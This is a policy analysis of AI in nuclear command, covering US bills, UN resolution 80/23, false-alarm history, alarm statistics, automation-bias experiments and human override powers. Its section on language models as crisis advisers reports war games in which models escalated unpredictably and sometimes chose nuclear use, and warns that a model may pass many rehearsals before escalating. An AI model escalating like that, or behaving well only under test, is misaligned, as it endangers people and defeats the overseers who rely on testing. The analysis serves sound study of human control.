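Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* on 17 March, according to her office's announcement, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026). The bill would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". This ban has no waiver, but the secretary of defense could waive the bill's separate limits on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time by certifying, among other things, that a system errs no more often than trained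 people.

Senator Slotkin's office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) says that the president alone, not machines, should make the decision to launch. The bill's wording does not quite match that reason, because it covers execution, which comes after the decision. As drafted, the bill stops software from carrying out the president's order, but not from warning the president that an attack has begun or recommending a response.

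Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* goes further. She introduced it on 2 June as S. 4656, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. Section 6 would forbid the department to use AI to execute a nuclear launch or to select targets for a nuclear weapon. However, section 3 lists both uses among the "high-consequence" applications that a senior official may approve after testing and legal review. A critic named González told Responsible Statecraft that describing the bill as a ban on military use of AI was misleading. That seems too harsh for nuclear weapons, since section 6 makes no exception for approved uses. But a Pentagon lawyer could argue that Congress would hardly create an approval process for something it had banned. Deleting one line from section 3 would remove this ambiguity.

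The approval process itself is demanding. An official at or above the rank of under secretary would have to confirm in writing that the department had

- tested the system realistically, against a simulated adversary where feasible
- recorded its known limitations and ways of failing
- given trained operators clear procedures for overriding it or shutting it down
- prepared a fallback in case it failed
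- kept logs good enough for a later investigation.

Congress would receive notice of a new category of use 15 days before it began, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. Each application would need an identified decision-maker, or chain of them, with "authority and practical ability" to pause or override it. They would have to receive the information they need to understand the application's important outputs, but only "to the extent technically feasible", which may be very little for an opaque neural network.

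The safeguards might not apply to a warning model. The bill's definitions give nuclear command as an example of a high-consequence use, but the list of uses that the secretary must designate includes only nuclear targeting and launch. The full safeguards would cover a model that raised alarms only if the secretary chose to add that use. The bill would also require contractors to report security breaches and worrying model behaviour within 72 hours or seven days, depending on the type, but only if they supply "frontier" models, meaning large or general-purpose ones that the secretary designates. This duty could therefore miss a defence firm that makes a small, specialised model.

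### The Senate committee's text

The proposal with the best prospects is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2027 defence act, which the committee finished on 10 June. It largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The Republican majority included it in the basic draft, so it began with support from both parties. According to Liang, it would bar using AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Unlike Gillibrand's bill, it does not ban AI in nuclear targeting.

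For autonomous weapons and other military AI, the committee would write the directive's review process into law and define "human judgment" in more detail. Systems would need human supervision, a way to stop them, a fail-safe that restores manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that the systems work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Liang notes that the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

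The committee would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Serious failures are rare, but a record of smaller errors can reveal a fault before it causes a disaster. The repository ought to include events like the 1979 training tape incident. But that incident involved ordinary software, and the Senate Armed Services Committee describes the provision as covering autonomous weapons and "AI capabilities", so an identical accident today might not qualify.

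The House committee's version would require less of the department, which would have a year to update its policy, including procedures to identify which commanders or operators are responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping the use of force.

The wording of these texts affects what they would allow. The table applies their nuclear clauses to the same five cases used for the national pledges.

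| Text | AI raises only alarm | AI ranks options | AI drafts plan | Software authenticates | Machine triggers launch authorised in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Arguable | Contrary to policy |
| Slotkin's bill | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Arguable | Barred |
| Gillibrand's bill | Allowed | Arguable | Barred if AI picks targets | Arguable | Barred |
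| Senate committee's text | Allowed | Arguable | Allowed | Allowed | Arguable |

No rule in the table restricts a lone alarm from an AI system, which may be the most likely way for AI to contribute to a mistaken launch. The committee's ban on AI in the "decision" would bind later administrations, although nobody has seriously proposed using AI that way. Read strictly, it might also cover an AI that ranks the options. But it covers a machine authorised in advance to launch less clearly than the ban on "execution" does, because a defender of the machine could insist that the leader had already decided.

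The definition of AI matters for that last case too. Slotkin and Gillibrand both use the definition in a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. A crude trigger wired to blast sensors might fall outside that definition, and so outside the ban, despite being fully automatic. The committee's text avoids this because it covers autonomous technology as well as AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

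All three texts apply to the Defense Department, so none would cover an assessment that the Central Intelligence Agency drafted with a language model and sent to the president. Neither Slotkin's bill nor Gillibrand's sets a penalty, and few people could show that a violation had injured them personally, which American courts require before they will hear a case. Congress would have to enforce the rules by demanding documents, holding hearings or withholding money. Because Congress can respond only to breaches it learns about, the reporting duties are at least as important as the bans.

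In mid-November 2026 the committee's text was still not law. BillTrack50 (2026) records that the Senate withdrew a motion to take up its defence bill on 23 July. After the November elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a joint version, and that total spending was the hardest point of dispute. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the committee, expected the defence policy and spending bills to "get resolved at the same time". Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bills, like any others, will lapse if they have not become law when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. The ideas would probably return. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee after the Democrats' victory.

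### Laws in other nuclear states

The other governments' pledges on human control come from strategies, white papers, diplomatic reports and summit statements, not from legislation. Where other nuclear states have laws on command, these mainly settle who can order a launch. Pakistan's National Command Authority Act of 2010 places the forces under a body chaired by the prime minister, and French defence regulations reserve the order to the president. Neither was written with AI in the warning system in mind.

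North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces is an exception. It provides that if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. The law leaves unclear whether a machine would launch the strike or officers would act on standing orders. If a machine would launch it, the law requires a type of launch that Slotkin's bill would prohibit.

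### Resolution 80/23

The only global text devoted to the subject is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, adopted on 1 December 2025. It has a preamble and four numbered clauses. The preamble expresses concern that AI could distort decisions and leave less time to make them, and that malfunctions, intrusion, biased training data or invented outputs could lead to accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It also takes note of the pledges by China and the United States in 2024 and by France and Britain.

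Clause 1 "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, whether or not the systems use AI, until the world eliminates nuclear weapons. This is broader than a promise about launch decisions, because NC3 also includes satellites, warning computers and communications. The clause does not define control or oversight, so a government could argue that a person watching a screen provides both.

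Clause 2 urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "affirming and operationalizing" human control, and to state that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" to use the weapons. It also invites them to tell other states how they put this into practice, voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". "Operationalizing" human control means more than declaring support for it, but the exception for national security is wide enough to cover almost everything an outsider would want to know. The phrase about initiating decisions is also ambiguous. If a model raises the only alarm and the president then has seven minutes to respond, the model has arguably initiated the decision.

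Clause 3 calls for common understandings and for confidence-building measures, which are steps, such as exchanging information, that make states less likely to misread one another. The last clause puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026.

The resolution is not legally binding, although it uses the word "demands". Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can make recommendations to states on peace and security but cannot give them orders. A state that defied the resolution would face only criticism. The Security Council can issue binding decisions, but five nuclear-armed states can veto them.

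The Assembly adopted the text by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, had approved it on 6 November by 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). Six of the nine states that voted against it in the Assembly have nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea), and the other three are Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China, India and Pakistan, the other nuclear-armed states, abstained.

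*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) summarises the reasons governments gave. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. Those states know the systems, and only they could change them, but they had no talks on the subject under way. The Assembly might therefore have waited indefinitely for them to go first.

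France, Britain and the United States objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3. This is accurate, since the only benefits the preamble mentions concern disarmament and its verification, but the objection is to the text's balance rather than its demand. In 2022 all three had promised to keep humans involved in informing and executing nuclear decisions, and the resolution does not forbid AI that helps people do those things. The request for published, operational policies may have troubled them more than the omission of these benefits, but they did not give that as a reason.

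The American vote was also part of a wider change in policy. On the same day in November, the United States opposed a more general resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. Klare reports that the United States warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology.

China's reasoning resembled that of the Western powers, though it abstained. Pakistan thought the text was too narrow because AI and nuclear weapons also create dangers outside NC3. One example would be an AI-planned conventional strike that hits a nuclear command post. Pakistan also said the drafters had overlooked differences in how nuclear states manage their systems and how much they disclose. A small arsenal may need secrecy to survive in a way that America's submarines do not.

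Four of the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises voted "no". Mennesson and Harjani infer that even a non-binding text can create expectations, and that these states wanted to prevent them. That may be right, but the votes are weak evidence. Russia objected to the forum, and the United States opposed UN resolutions on military AI in general, so both might have voted against a text they thought would have no effect.

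In October 2026, an Indian delegate told the First Committee that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should decide on nuclear use, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The agenda guaranteed an opportunity to propose a successor to resolution 80/23 but did not guarantee a vote, and it is unclear whether the committee adopted one at that session.

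### Declarations and conferences

Two political documents on military AI came before the resolution. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. The first version called on states to maintain human control and involvement for actions critical to nuclear decisions. The version that dozens of governments endorsed from November 2023 onward omits that sentence. It keeps general good practices, such as senior oversight, trained staff, testing, and the ability to shut off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Those measures would help in a warning centre, but a state can endorse the declaration without promising anything about nuclear weapons.

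The Blueprint for Action, from a summit in Seoul in September 2024, restored the sentence on nuclear weapons. Around 60 states endorsed it, including Pakistan and the three Western nuclear powers, but not China or Russia. Neither document is a treaty, so a government that broke its commitments would embarrass itself, but the other states would have no legal claim against it.

The NPT review conference in May 2026 ended without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) says it also failed to address AI and nuclear weapons. The pledges in the American, French and Russian reports to the conference therefore remain separate national statements. An agreed sentence would have had Russian and Chinese support as well as Western, because the treaty's members include all five of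 the nuclear-weapon states it recognises and its review conferences work by consensus.

At their first review conference, in December 2026, the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warned about AI in early warning, command and communications, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended. The treaty legally binds its 75 parties, but none of them has nuclear weapons, and in their declaration they asked for action only from states that have rejected the treaty.

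China and the United States could act on what they agree in their direct talks. So far, the only public nuclear content of those talks is the 2024 affirmation and the unwritten understanding that Bessent described. Neither is binding, and without a procedure for carrying them out, it would be hard to say what counted as a breach.

### Can one state check another's promise about software?

The main objection to all these international texts is that nobody can verify compliance with them. Arms control has usually limited things that inspectors can count. American and Russian inspectors used to visit each other's bases and count the warheads on individual missiles, and satellites can photograph silos. Software can't be checked in these ways. No state will show a rival the code that protects its nuclear forces, since the rival could exploit any weakness in it. If an inspector did see the code,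 a technician could replace it overnight. Even full access to a machine-learning model's parameters would not show how it would behave in a crisis.

Human control is even harder to inspect, because the promise covers what people do as well as what machines do. Two countries could install identical software, and the officers in one might examine every alarm while those in the other pressed "confirm" out of habit. Careful drafting does not help much, because even if a rule clearly requires a named officer to look at data from a second sensor, a foreign government can't see into the warning centre to check whether the officer did so.

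The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a strong historical example for the sceptics. It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme for years after joining it.

A promise that cannot be verified can still be useful if its benefit does not depend on the other side believing it. In January 1994 the American and Russian presidents agreed to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other's countries. Nobody could verify this, crews could restore the old targets within minutes, and critics called it symbolic. But an American missile whose default target was the open ocean would land there if it were launched by accident, whatever the Russians believed. Keeping a person in charge of a launch order is similar, since a country that prevents its own mistaken launch is safer even if its rival cheats.

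The argument is weaker for early warning, where a government may think that cheating, or automating faster, would gain it minutes. If it suspects its rival of doing so, it has a reason to do the same, and a promise it cannot verify will not reassure it. Unverifiable pledges are therefore more credible for the launch decision, where breaking them gains little, than for the warning systems that inform it.

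Shared procedures can provide some evidence where declarations can't. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately if an accidental or unexplained nuclear incident, or unidentified objects detected by their warning systems, created a risk of nuclear war. Each also promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use. That promise is as hard to check as any pledge about AI, but a notification gives the other side something to compare with its own sensor data. States could similarly agree to report serious false alarms and whether software contributed to them. Governments would be reluctant to admit such failures to an adversary, so the absence of a report wouldn't show that none had occurred, but a prompt call during an actual alarm could stop the other side from misreading what it saw.

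Domestic law provides another partial substitute. American testers and members of Congress can have access that no foreign inspector will get, and a rival can at least read the statute that grants it. Breaking a law in secret also requires more people to stay silent than quietly dropping a policy does. This is a good reason to prefer the Senate committee's text, with its testing and incident records, to another declaration. But the reassurance depends on a legislature that can embarrass its own government, so Washington could draw little comfort from a similar law in Beijing or Pyongyang.

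Mennesson and Harjani defend resolution 80/23 on different grounds, arguing that it gives later negotiations a point of reference and a regular forum, from which norms and confidence-building measures can gradually develop. The Soviet germ-warfare programme shows that a norm will not stop a government that sees a large military advantage in breaking it. For most states, a machine that can launch without a person offers no such advantage. The exception is a state that expects an enemy to kill its leaders before they can give an order. A declaration would not remove that fear, which motivated the Soviet Perimeter system and is written into North Korea's law.

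## Human supervision of machine warnings

Most of these rules assume that a person watching a warning system will catch its mistakes. In June 1980, after a run of false alarms, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown assured President Carter that "human safeguards", meaning the people who read the data, left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". His memos are among the declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

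Supervision means watching and judging what a system reports. The argument that it prevents mistaken launches has four premises:

1. Warning systems sometimes report attacks that are not happening.
2. A person can notice that a report is wrong.
3. That person has enough time, and some evidence that does not come from the faulty equipment.
4. The person will act on what they notice.

If any of these is false, the supervisor may add nothing.

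### How often the systems were wrong

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two American senators for the Armed Services Committee, has the best public figures on how often duty officers held conferences to discuss a sensor reading. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats.

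Four events in those eighteen months led to higher-level conferences with senior officers. One was a piece of old rocket falling out of orbit. Another was a Soviet training exercise in which the early path of one of four missiles suggested it might reach the United States. The sensors had detected that launch correctly, and people had to work out its purpose. The other two were the false alarms of November 1979 and 3 June 1980. Officers have never convened the final type of conference, which brings in the president.

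NORAD estimated that computers and communications equipment also produced false data two or three times a year, though nobody kept records before June 1980. The GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that false reports of launches could happen again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

AI could improve warning systems. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Similar software could look for odd patterns in sensor readings and flag a faulty instrument. But according to the Arms Control Association, a model trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks might mistake a conventional strike, or a single nuclear explosion meant as a demonstration, for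 the start of an all-out attack.

### Four false alarms

On 5 October 1960, a new radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and its computer reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. The political scientist Nathan Orlando recounts the incident in an article in the journal *Survival* that the Russian outlet RTVI has summarised. He writes that the radar station traced the signals to the moon rising over Norway and corrected the report before NORAD had briefed the president.

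The records are unclear about what caused the alarm of 9 November 1979, which is usually attributed to a training tape. Staff were testing software on NORAD's live computers with a simulated Soviet attack, and the simulation reached the regular warning displays. GAO attributes this to someone inadvertently feeding test data into the live system. NORAD's commander was not sure whether a person, a computer or both had made the error, and engineers could not reproduce the exact failure. Whatever the exact fault, the alarm stemmed from a human decision to run tests on the live system. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but did not get the money. After the alarm, it got a $16 million test centre.

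The displays showed 1,400 missiles, according to another National Security Archive collection. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the displays matched what officers expected of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos. Leaders rejected the alarm after six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm any missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. Even so, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, wrote that Carter's national security adviser was a minute away from phoning the president when he learned that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates was recalling what the adviser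 had told him, so his account deserves some caution.

Early on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled America's bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The cause was apparently a 46-cent circuit in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD constantly transmitted attack messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the circuit randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD had no display of what it was sending.

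SAC's officers phoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. According to Hart and Goldwater, every command post dismissed the alarm within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missiles appeared again. Brown later told Carter that engineers could not make the suspect circuit fail in further tests, so it is not certain that the circuit caused the false alarm.

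On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system mistook sunlight on high clouds for the exhaust of five American missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report the warning to his superiors. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, treated the alarm as false, and waited for confirmation that never came. Orlando thinks Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had reported it. That is a guess, because they never had to decide, and they might have doubted the warning too.

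People caught these errors in two ways. Petrov, like the American officers in 1980, asked whether the reported attack made sense. Asking this would not have exposed the 1979 simulation, which looked like a plausible attack, and it could lead an officer to dismiss a real but small attack. In 1979 and 1980, officers could also compare the processed warning with the sensors' own data. Satellites and one type of radar sent their data directly to all four main command posts as well as through NORAD. The other radars sent theirs only to NORAD, so the other posts had no sensor data from those radars to compare with the warning.

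Officers could not make this comparison if a model merged the satellite and radar data and showed them only the combined result. The Arms Control Association proposes a "firebreak", which would keep warning systems separate from the systems that authorise nuclear use and require a person to carry information from one to the other. This would stop a false alarm from spreading automatically, but it would help that person recognise a false alarm only if they could also see the original data.

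### Noticing is not enough

In 1980 officers quickly realised that the alarm was false, but the response continued. SAC's rules required the duty officer to alert the bomber force at any indication of an attack, so crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. A conference called partly to end the incident triggered the launch procedure for the Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD chronology (Budura, 1980), shows that the conference ended about half an hour after the first false missiles appeared, which is about as long as a Soviet land-based missile would have taken to arrive.

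None of these steps was close to a nuclear launch, and Hart and Goldwater defend the bomber alert as a sensible precaution. But an opponent may notice such precautions. In 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who saw American forces going on alert might put their own forces on alert and start a chain reaction. An unnamed official could only hope that the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

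NORAD added a display of its outgoing messages and replaced the blank attack messages with ordinary test signals. SAC would no longer alert its bombers until NORAD reported medium or high confidence in a warning, or data directly from the sensors showed an attack. This gave the officers' judgement more weight but could delay the alert in a real attack.

Petrov's case is harder to reconcile with the argument because, by Orlando's account, he had to break the rules to act on his doubts. For supervision to work, a state has to let officers hold back a warning. That freedom could also delay the response to a real attack, which is why some strategists favour automatic retaliation. Orlando thinks machines should not make launch decisions, though he concedes that an enemy would be less likely to attack if it suspected that machines might make them.

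### What four successes can show

Nobody can estimate from these cases how often people would fail. An officer who rejected every alarm without looking at the evidence would have the same perfect record, because no alarm has been real. The cases are also a biased sample, because if someone had believed a false alarm and started a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to record it.

Four successes would be weak evidence even without this problem. A person who failed half the time would still get four in a row right about one time in sixteen. There is a larger sample from 1979 and early 1980, when American officers assessed 147 possible threats and none led to the conference that includes the president. With no failures in 147 trials, a failure rate above about 2% is unlikely, by the statistical rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials. But the rule applies only if the trials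 were alike, and most of the 147 probably looked much less like an attack than the 1979 simulation did.

Scott Sagan, who studied these incidents at Stanford, argues that officials could have reacted more dangerously if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Relations between Moscow and Washington were very bad in 1983, so Petrov's case is some evidence that a person can stay calm in such a period, though it is only one case.

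### How much to believe an alarm

A calculation with invented figures shows why the political situation matters so much. Suppose that in peacetime the chance of a real attack in any hour is one in ten million. Suppose also that the warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in one hour out of 100,000, or about once every eleven years.

Over ten million hours, which is more than a thousand years, there would be one real attack and about 100 false alarms. An alarm would therefore be genuine only about 1% of the time, even though the system almost never misses an attack. In general, if p is the chance of an attack, d the chance of detecting it and f the chance of a false alarm when there is no attack:

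chance that an alarm is genuine = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Now suppose a crisis raises the chance of attack to one in 10,000 per hour, or about 3% over two weeks. The same alarm from the same equipment would then be genuine about 91% of the time.

A second sensor can have as large an effect in peacetime. Suppose it also detects 99% of attacks and wrongly confirms only 0.1% of the first sensor's false alarms. If both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real rises from 1% to about 91%. But if a shared fault makes the second sensor repeat half of the first one's false alarms, the chance rises only to about 2%.

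| Situation | Genuine alarms in ten million hours | False alarms in ten million hours | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, one sensor | 0.99 | 100 | About 1% |
| Crisis, one sensor | 990 | 100 | About 91% |
| Peacetime, confirmed by an independent sensor | 0.98 | 0.1 | About 91% |
| Peacetime, confirmed by a sensor that repeats half the false alarms | 0.98 | 50 | About 2% |

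In peacetime, an officer who receives a single uncorroborated alarm should assume it is false. An AI model that cut false alarms by 90% would not change this, because an alarm would still be genuine only about 9% of the time.

A crisis is a harder case. One alarm in eleven would still be false, which is a grave risk when the response is a nuclear strike. The 91% figure also depends on the one-in-10,000 chance of attack, which no sensor measures and which comes from leaders' views of their enemy. If they think they are in such a crisis but the real danger is still at its peacetime level, they will be 91% sure of an alarm that has a 1% chance of being true.

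The supervisor is in effect another sensor, so the last row of the table applies to people as well. An officer who can check separate data may add a great deal, but one who sees only the model's output and agrees with half of its false alarms adds almost nothing.

### Do people defer to the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, respond to military advice from AI. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received a suggestion and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion came from an AI or a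 human analyst, whether it was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

People with a middling background in AI changed their answers most often after AI advice, 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Skilled people changed their answers less often. The rate was 18% among those who had got every practice round right and more than 25% among those who had got none right.

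The advice was sometimes correct, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The main results therefore show how much AI advice influences people, not how often it misleads them.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured errors directly. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

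This is encouraging for the argument, but the experiment was quite different from work in a missile warning centre. The cadets were students who took part for a small amount of course credit, and they made only 20 such errors in total. The experiment could not test whether people miss a threat that the machine does not flag. The AI was also wrong about half the time, and a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people make more of these errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A good warning model would be right almost every time, so its supervisors might be less alert than the cadets were.

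People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under great stress, rejected the identification. In the experiment, they classed 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians' as rejections of correct AI advice. Those figures probably overstate distrust, because the number of trials they are based on is close to the total for all easier rounds with AI advice. They therefore seem to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it.

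### Language models as crisis advisers

The experiments with aircraft involved simple suggestions. A language model could instead interpret a whole crisis for a leader, and researchers have used war games to see what such models recommend. Orlando's article quotes a study in which several models played against one another in simulated conflicts. Most escalated, even in scenarios that began without a dispute, and all showed sudden escalation that was hard to predict. They tended to build up weapons in response to each other, and in rare cases chose to use nuclear weapons.

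These results are weak evidence of how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis, because the rate in a game depends on the scenario, the instructions and the permitted moves. To show that models are more reckless than people, researchers would need people to play the same game. The study cites earlier work in which computer models escalated more than humans did, but those were not language models. The software is also old. Orlando supports his argument with the failure of ChatGPT-4, a 2023 model, to explain its own reasoning, and developers have released far more capable models since.

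A larger limitation is that the models in the games made the decisions themselves instead of advising a person. An adviser's influence depends on the person receiving the advice, who might ignore a reckless suggestion or, when tired, might find it persuasive. A more relevant study would copy the design of the aircraft experiments, giving officers good and bad advice from a model during a simulated crisis and measuring how often they followed each. The games still give a reason to be cautious about relying on tests, because a model may behave well in many rehearsals before it suddenly escalates.

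### Explanations, confidence scores and training

Better information about the machine's reasoning might help if people sometimes defer to it too much, but the evidence on explanations is mixed. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple, or that take too much effort to follow, can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For a warning officer, a link to the raw satellite image may be more useful than a paragraph on why the model classified it as showing a missile.

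In the 1960 alarm, the computer gave a confidence score of 99.9%, but the object was the moon. Such a score may measure how closely a signal resembles the missiles in the system's data, whereas the chance that an attack is under way also depends on how likely an attack was before the signal arrived. Developers can check the score against years of harmless sensor readings, but not against real nuclear attacks.

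The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust, which it would be in ordinary life. But in this experiment the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the cadets could not use the description to judge whether the advice was right. A system's impressive test record could likewise make an officer less wary when the system is wrong.

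Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, which includes courses on warfare and on working with AI, may explain why cadets made fewer errors, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, and the researchers did not assign training at random. Once they accounted for which group people belonged to, knowledge of AI did not predict fewer errors, so the benefit may come from something else about the cadets. Short courses may also carry a risk, because in the nine-country results people with a little knowledge of AI were more easily swayed than people with almost none.

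Practice at spotting false alarms seems a more direct remedy, but too much of it could lead officers to dismiss a real attack. Hart and Goldwater noted an "air of confusion" in the command posts in June 1980 after officers had decided the data were wrong. They asked whether the same crews could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come just before it. They also doubted that a checklist could cover every situation, and wondered whether training gave officers the right balance between following a checklist and using judgement.

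## Human intervention and the power to override

An officer who notices that a warning is wrong still needs a way to act on that judgement. An override is a person's power to stop, reverse or disregard what a system does or recommends, and it takes four forms. A person can withhold authorisation, as when a duty officer declines to release a missile report. They can halt an action under way, for example by cancelling a report that software is already sending. They can disregard advice, as when a president rejects the option that software ranked first. They can also switch a system off, as when an engineer takes a faulty program off the network.

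| Power | Authority | Time | Information | Working control | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold authorisation | Permission to refuse | Enough to check before answering | Evidence from outside the system that wants approval | A step the system cannot take alone | Nothing happens |
| Halt an action under way | Permission to stop it without asking a superior | Less than the action takes to finish | A live view of what the system is doing | A stop command that reaches the system | A half-finished action that does no harm |
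| Disregard advice | Freedom to choose differently | Enough to form another view | A second source of facts and options | A way to issue a different order | A plan that does not depend on the advice |
| Switch a system off | Permission to work without it | Enough to hand over its tasks | Signs that the system itself is faulty | A switch that the fault cannot disable | Staff or a backup able to do the job |

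A system's safe state determines what happens when the officer does nothing. A system that needs authorisation will not act if the officer is confused or cut off, but one that the officer can only halt will complete the action.

The power to switch off a model is often the hardest to use, because a warning centre that shuts down its only working model can no longer detect an attack. Some designs even make it dangerous to do nothing. According to War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, early B-52 bombers carried a device that would detonate their nuclear bombs if the crew were incapacitated and the aircraft dropped below a set altitude.

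### Nothing to stop after launch

A ballistic missile's engines burn out within minutes, and its warheads then coast to their targets. The United States fits destruct charges to missiles on test flights but not to armed ones. An enemy who learned the destruct signal could use it to defeat a retaliatory strike. Operators therefore cannot override an armed missile after launch or return it to a safe state. Bombers, by contrast, fly for hours, and their crews can turn back.

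This makes "on the loop" a very weak safeguard for a missile launch. If software began the launch of a land-based missile and an officer held a cancel button, the officer might have two minutes to press it, which is the Nuclear Threat Initiative's estimate for the whole launch process. A requirement for human control has to apply earlier, when people can still withhold the warning report, the decision, the order, or the crew's turn of the key.

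The 2022 American pledge, as quoted by ChinaTalk, also covers decisions to "terminate" nuclear use. Missiles in flight cannot be recalled, so terminating their use can only mean launching no more of them. A president who has lost contact with the submarines cannot order them to stop firing, so the pledge depends on communications that survive the first exchange.

Future weapons could change this. Vaddi imagines a president approving one broad option, after which autonomous systems already in the region find and strike their own targets. He does not think the president would necessarily approve each strike. But a weapon that circles for an hour before striking leaves time to call it back, so a power to halt it would be worth requiring, provided it could still receive the command.

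### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based system that fires at aircraft and missiles. An Army psychologist who had worked with it since the 1970s described its two modes in an essay for CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank. The crew have a formal veto in both modes. In semi-automatic mode a crew member orders the shot, and in automatic mode the system fires unless the crew stop it.

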